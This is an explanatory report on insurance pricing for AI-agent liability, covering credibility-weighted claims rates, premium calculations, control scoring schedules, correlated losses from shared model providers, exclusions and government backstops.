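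### Blending tests with claims

An insurer may have only test results for its first customers, but it collects claims data over time. Actuaries combine an initial estimate with later claims by credibility weighting, which gives each source more weight the more information it contains.

Suppose tests suggest 2 claims per million uses, after the insurer has converted failures into claims. It decides to trust this estimate as much as a record of one million real uses. Customers with comparable systems then log three million real uses and make one claim. The blended rate is

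(2 + 1) / (1 + 3) = 0.75 claims per million uses

The claims alone would give 0.33. The blended rate is closer to that than to 2 because real use has three-quarters of the weight.

A weight of one million uses implies that the test-based estimate of 2 is typically wrong by about 1.4. This is because, in the standard statistical model for this calculation, the weight (in millions of uses) is the estimated rate divided by the square of its typical error. An insurer that thought the typical error was only 1 would use a weight of two million, and its blended rate would be (4 + 1) / (2 + 3) = 1.0.

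A much larger weight would be hard to defend, because OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates had errors and converting failures into claims adds uncertainty.

The blended rate is also uncertain. Under the same model, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.15 and 1.8 per million, so the insurer should not treat the difference between 0.75 and 1.0 as precise.

An update to the underlying model makes old claims less relevant. If the insurer decides that the update halves the relevance of its experience, the three million uses count as 1.5 million and the one claim as half a claim:

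(2 + 0.5) / (1 + 1.5) = 1.0 claims per million uses

The rate rises by a third even though nobody has made another claim, because the insurer has less reason to rely on a good record. This assumes that tests of the new version still suggest 2 claims per million. One half is a judgment, but the insurer can base it on how many results changed in a fixed retest set.

Late claims need a different correction. If customers have so far reported only half of the claims that three million uses will eventually produce, the insurer should count only 1.5 million uses but still count the reported claim in full. Without any model update, the blended rate would be (2 + 1) / (1 + 1.5) = 1.2. An insurer that ignored the delay would charge too little when its business was growing fastest.

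### From a claims rate to a premium

Suppose a retailer's agent will handle four million requests next year. The table uses the first blended rate and hypothetical values for everything else.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.75 claims per million × 4 million uses | 3 claims |
| × $20,000 per claim | $60,000 |
| × 0.9 for the system, because tested shutdown and rollback reduce severity | $54,000 |
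| × 1.0 for the sector, because the severity estimate comes from other retailers | $54,000 |
| × 1.1 for accumulation | $59,400 |
| ÷ 0.65 for expenses and profit | about $91,400 |

An insurer that used the formula without expenses, dividing only by 0.95, would charge about $62,500. With the same running costs, it would expect to lose about $24,300 on this customer.

Xu and colleagues add a charge for volatile losses. Their premium is

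(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

where θ covers ordinary costs and λ sets the price of volatility. Consider two customers who each have an expected loss of $54,000. The first makes many small claims, and its worst 5% of years cost $120,000 on average. The second has a 1% chance of losing $5.4 million and otherwise loses nothing, so its worst 5% of years cost $1.08 million on average. If λ is 0.05, the charge is $6,000 for the first customer and $54,000 for the second.

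The second customer should pay more because the insurer has to hold more capital for it. A performance evaluation will rarely detect such a risk, so the insurer has to estimate it from the agent's permissions, the money it can move and the worst red-teaming results.

### A schedule, a minimum or an underwriter's judgment?

The system factor of 0.9 in the example could come from a points schedule. Trout and colleagues suggest a composite score for AI agents, like the fire-protection scores that property insurers use. It would reflect how current the guardrails are, how strong the monitoring is, how the agent performs in stress tests and how well the company governs it. If the price already uses a tested failure rate, the schedule should leave out ordinary test performance to avoid counting it twice.

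| Item | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Time to detect and stop a failure, measured in drills | 30 |
| Limits on payments and permissions | 25 |
| Alerts when tools fail or performance drifts | 25 |
| Records of approvals, incidents and repairs | 20 |

If 50 points gives a factor of 1 and each extra ten points takes off 0.05, the factor ranges from 1.25 to 0.75. A customer with 70 points gets a factor of 0.9.

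A schedule treats similar applicants alike, and a company can see which repairs would lower its premium. But because the points are added together, a company with excellent records and no way to stop its agent could score as well as one with poor records and a good way to stop its agent. Applicants will also start with the points that are cheapest to earn.

Minimum requirements work better for controls that nothing else can replace. An insurer might refuse any applicant that keeps no logs or has nobody with the power to shut an agent down. According to CSIS, underwriters at Beazley already ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. A minimum is quick to check, but it gives a company no reason to exceed it.

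An underwriter's judgment can handle cases the schedule's designers did not foresee, such as an agent that controls laboratory equipment. But it is harder to check, especially if underwriters record ratings that don't reflect what they thought, as sometimes happened in directors' and officers' insurance.

A sensible approach would be to set a short list of minimum requirements, use a schedule to price every applicant who meets them, and let the underwriter adjust that price by a limited amount, perhaps 10% either way. The underwriter should have to record the reason for any adjustment before seeing any claims, so that the insurer can later compare the adjusted prices with the unadjusted ones.

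### Setting the weights and checking them

Before claims data exist, the best evidence for how many points a control should earn is how much money it saves in tests run with and without it. If an automatic stop cuts the average loss per fault from $5,000 to $2,000 and better records save $300, the stop should earn about ten times as many points as the records.

Some controls, such as clear responsibility for AI, are hard to test this way. For those, an insurer can ask several experts to independently estimate losses for the same invented applicants. If one expert thinks a control halves losses and another thinks it does nothing, the control should have a small weight.

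The insurer can then vary all the weights at random and see whose prices change most. Xu and colleagues ran 500 random variations as one check on their method. This identifies prices that are sensitive to the weights, but it doesn't show that the central estimate is right.

The first thing to check after claims arrive is calibration, meaning whether predicted claims match actual ones. If an insurer predicted 40 claims and received 60, its average rate was too low. If claims were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time.

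The second check compares loss ratios between customer groups with different scores. In this invented example, all three groups paid premiums that already reflected their scores.

| Score | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | $10 million | $8 million | 80% |
| 40 to 70 | $20 million | $12 million | 60% |
| Above 70 | $10 million | $4 million | 40% |

Customers with high scores have much lower losses for each dollar of premium, which shows that the price differences are too small. If the schedule were accurate, the three loss ratios would be about equal. To bring all three to 60%, the insurer would have to raise prices by a third for the lowest-scoring group and cut them by a third for the highest-scoring group. If the highest-scoring group had the worst loss ratio, its discount would be too large.

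One expensive claim can distort a loss ratio, so an insurer should also compare the number of claims. It would need about 385 claims in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference in claim frequency between two equally large groups. Few AI insurers will have that many soon. They can check failures and near misses earlier, but these are weak evidence of whether the dollar amounts are right.

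The insurer sees no claims from applicants it rejects, so it could insure a few low-scoring companies with small coverage limits to learn whether low scores predict losses.

### Changing the price during the policy

An AI agent can change enough in six months to make its original price badly wrong. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating tests about every quarter, with an audit in two rounds. A customer keeps its terms if it fixes the problems found in the first round. Otherwise, it may face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

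For example, if the model update comes halfway through the year and raises the retailer's claims rate from 0.75 to 1.0, the second half costs a third more, and the annual premium rises from $91,400 to about $106,600. If use also doubles in the second half, the premium reaches about $167,500, so growth in use matters much more here than the change in the claims rate.

An insurer should not change the price after every test result, because results vary by chance. An agent that fails 0.5% of tasks will average 15 failures in 3,000 test runs, but the count will typically vary by about four, or 26%. The contract could require a price change only when a retest shows a difference too large to be chance, with the size of the change set by a published table. The table should include cuts as well as increases, or customers will have a reason to avoid retests.

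Some controls may also weaken without any change to the software. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that underwriting and pricing may have to change as agents' transactions outpace the people who oversee them. If a retailer earned a discount because staff reviewed 100 payments a day, the insurer should test the reviewers again when the agent makes 1,000 a day.

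### Why a larger pool does not remove a shared risk

The signals so far describe one company and its system. Insurers also face losses that start outside the company, in something thousands of their customers share.

Xu and colleagues use a simple model of this. In most years, companies' losses are independent. With probability q, a shared failure occurs, and every company has a higher expected loss. As the number of customers grows, the variance of their average loss approaches

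q(1 − q) × (expected loss with the shared failure − expected loss without it)²

This expression doesn't depend on the number of customers. In a large enough pool, individual luck cancels out, so the average loss takes one of two values depending on the year. The expression is the variance between those two values.

Suppose each year has a 1% chance of a shared failure, and each company expects to lose $1 million in a year with one and $50,000 in a normal year. In either case, one company's losses typically differ from that year's average by $200,000.

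| Customers | Typical deviation of the average loss, independent losses only | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $221,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $97,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $95,000 |

Going from 100 customers to 10,000 hardly helps the insurer. With 10,000 customers, a failure shared by all of them costs $10 billion, about 17 times the losses the insurer expects in an average year. Each customer could account for $1 million of that loss even with excellent guardrails.

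Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A popular application can be a shared weak point too. Researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. A court ruling that expands liability could also raise the cost of thousands of policies at once.

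Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers could absorb one very large AI loss, but could not easily price an AI provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues cite this remark and regard dependence on a few model providers as the clearest new problem for insurers. They argue that most other AI risks resemble ones insurers already know.

Trout and colleagues think the danger is currently low or manageable through exclusions. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers also repair flaws quickly. But a backup helps less against mistakes that different providers' models share. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by the risk modeller CyberCube, says the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw is falling from months to hours, so developers may not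 repair flaws in time.

Many companies can quickly lose access to the same model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

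No test of a customer's agent could have predicted this. A tested backup would have reduced the harm, so an underwriter should ask for one. But a customer that switched to its backup would have been running a system with a different failure rate from the one its insurer had priced.

The withdrawal is a good example of a shared cause, but it isn't evidence of large insured losses. Customers could switch to other models, and many policies might not have paid for the interruption. Conventional policies often require "direct physical loss or damage", and a problem with an AI system may not qualify (Palanda, 2026, *Six Tips for Evaluating and Mitigating AI-Related Business Interruption Risk*).

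Insurers also have little basis for estimating how often it will happen again. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's new approach as de facto licensing of AI models. The administration had not published its framework by October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

### Limits, exclusions and an extra charge

The simplest response is to limit what the insurer will pay. Suppose the insurer in the example caps its payment to each customer at $100,000 in a year with a shared failure. In that year it pays $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and each customer bears the other $900,000. The typical deviation of the average loss falls from about $95,000 to $5,000.

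Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, including outages, defects and invented answers. This would protect the insurer but could remove much of the cover customers want to buy. If an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, for example, the insurer might blame the model and refuse to pay. To find the cause, a claims adjuster would need good logs, and might have to rerun the conversation on the underlying model alone and check the company's own instructions and data. A narrower exclusion could apply only when the same fault affects many of the insurer's customers within a few days.

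The policy also has to define what counts as a single event. Suppose one fault leads a retailer's agent to cheat 100 shoppers out of $5,000 each, and the retailer bears the first $10,000 of losses from each event. The insurer owes $490,000 if this counts as one event and nothing if it counts as 100. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest stating in the contract whether, for example, similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

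The insurer can then charge for the remaining shared risk. The charge covers the extra expected loss and the cost of holding capital for the bad year. Assume that investors want an 8% annual return on that capital.

| | No special limit | $100,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss per customer in a bad year | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra expected loss, at 1% | $9,500 | $500 |
| Cost of capital, at 8% | $76,000 | $4,000 |
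| Total charge per customer | $85,500 | $4,500 |

Without the limit, the charge is larger than the $50,000 the customer expects to lose in a normal year, so few customers would pay it. With the limit, it is about 9% of that amount, close to the 10% that the factor of 1.1 adds to the retailer's premium. Most of the charge depends on the size of the shared loss, not its probability, which helps because nobody knows the probability.

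The accumulation charge should be added to the premium, whereas Trout's formula applies it as a multiplier. With a multiplier, a company that halves its own failure rate also halves its accumulation charge, even though it depends on the model provider as much as before.

### Losses too large for private insurers

Even low limits don't make the largest losses insurable, because someone still has to bear the losses that policies don't cover. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion, such as an outage at a major supplier, and almost none above that. Model providers' cover is already far smaller than the claims they face. OpenAI's is reportedly capped at about $300 million, according to CSIS.

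One alternative is a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies. The companies would pay for one another's catastrophes, so each would have a reason to monitor the others' safety. But the insurer would have few members, and a shared failure could hurt several of them at once.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors, who lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. Investors would demand a high return for a risk they can't assess. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

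Governments can cover the highest layer of losses. In the US system for nuclear accidents, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI. A free government guarantee can encourage carelessness, so companies should pay for it and meet safety conditions. Governments may end up paying after a disaster even without a guarantee, but agreeing to one beforehand lets them ask for something in return.

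### Who pays for a detailed assessment?

A full assessment can cost more than the expected loss it helps to price. The evaluation for Armilla's early warranty cost $10,000 to $20,000. If a shop's agent handles 100,000 requests a year, with 0.75 claims per million requests and $20,000 per claim, the expected annual loss is $1,500, a tenth of the cost of a $15,000 assessment.

Larger companies can face the same problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, passing a check lowered a company's premium by about $6,200. A careful company would not spend $15,000 on an assessment to get that discount unless the assessment also helped it find faults or win customers.

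Trout and colleagues accept that hands-on underwriting will be too expensive for many buyers. They hope automated tests and data from model and cloud providers will reduce the cost, as automated scans did for small companies buying cyber cover. Testudo, which insures generative AI liability, told S&P Global it can already quote within an hour, using high-level facts about the customer's model provider, application and business. Those facts help insurers judge exposure and accumulation, but give little evidence of whether the customer's guardrails work.

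For small customers, an insurer could combine a quick quote with a low limit, a few minimum requirements and random audits. If it fully assessed 5% of them each year at $15,000 per assessment, the cost would average $750 per customer. That is still half of the shop's expected loss, so the smallest customers would need a cheaper audit, perhaps a check of their logs and payment limits.

### When competitors stop asking

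Detailed assessment is also hard to maintain when insurers compete for business. A careless insurer can grow for years before its mistakes become visible, even though a careful one should in theory win by offering good companies a lower price.

In the example of 1,000 companies, 220 failed the check, and their fair price was about $41,800. Suppose a rival offers cover without any check for $25,000 and attracts all 220. It collects $5.5 million a year in premiums, but its expected claims are $9.2 million. Until those claims arrive, the rival appears to be growing profitably, and the first insurer's managers may question a check that is losing them customers.

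Trout and colleagues believe this happened in cyber insurance. Competition made it harder for underwriters to insist on multi-factor authentication, and they argue that earlier pressure from reinsurers could have lessened the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. That is plausible, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

They want reinsurers, which cover part of insurers' losses, and industry bodies to press for minimum standards, because competition law limits what rival insurers can agree among themselves. AIUC would benefit if insurers required a standard like its own.

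A reinsurer could instead ask each insurer to report its premiums and claims by score band, along with the share of customers it tested. If an insurer grew quickly while testing fewer customers, the reinsurer could charge it more before the claims arrived.
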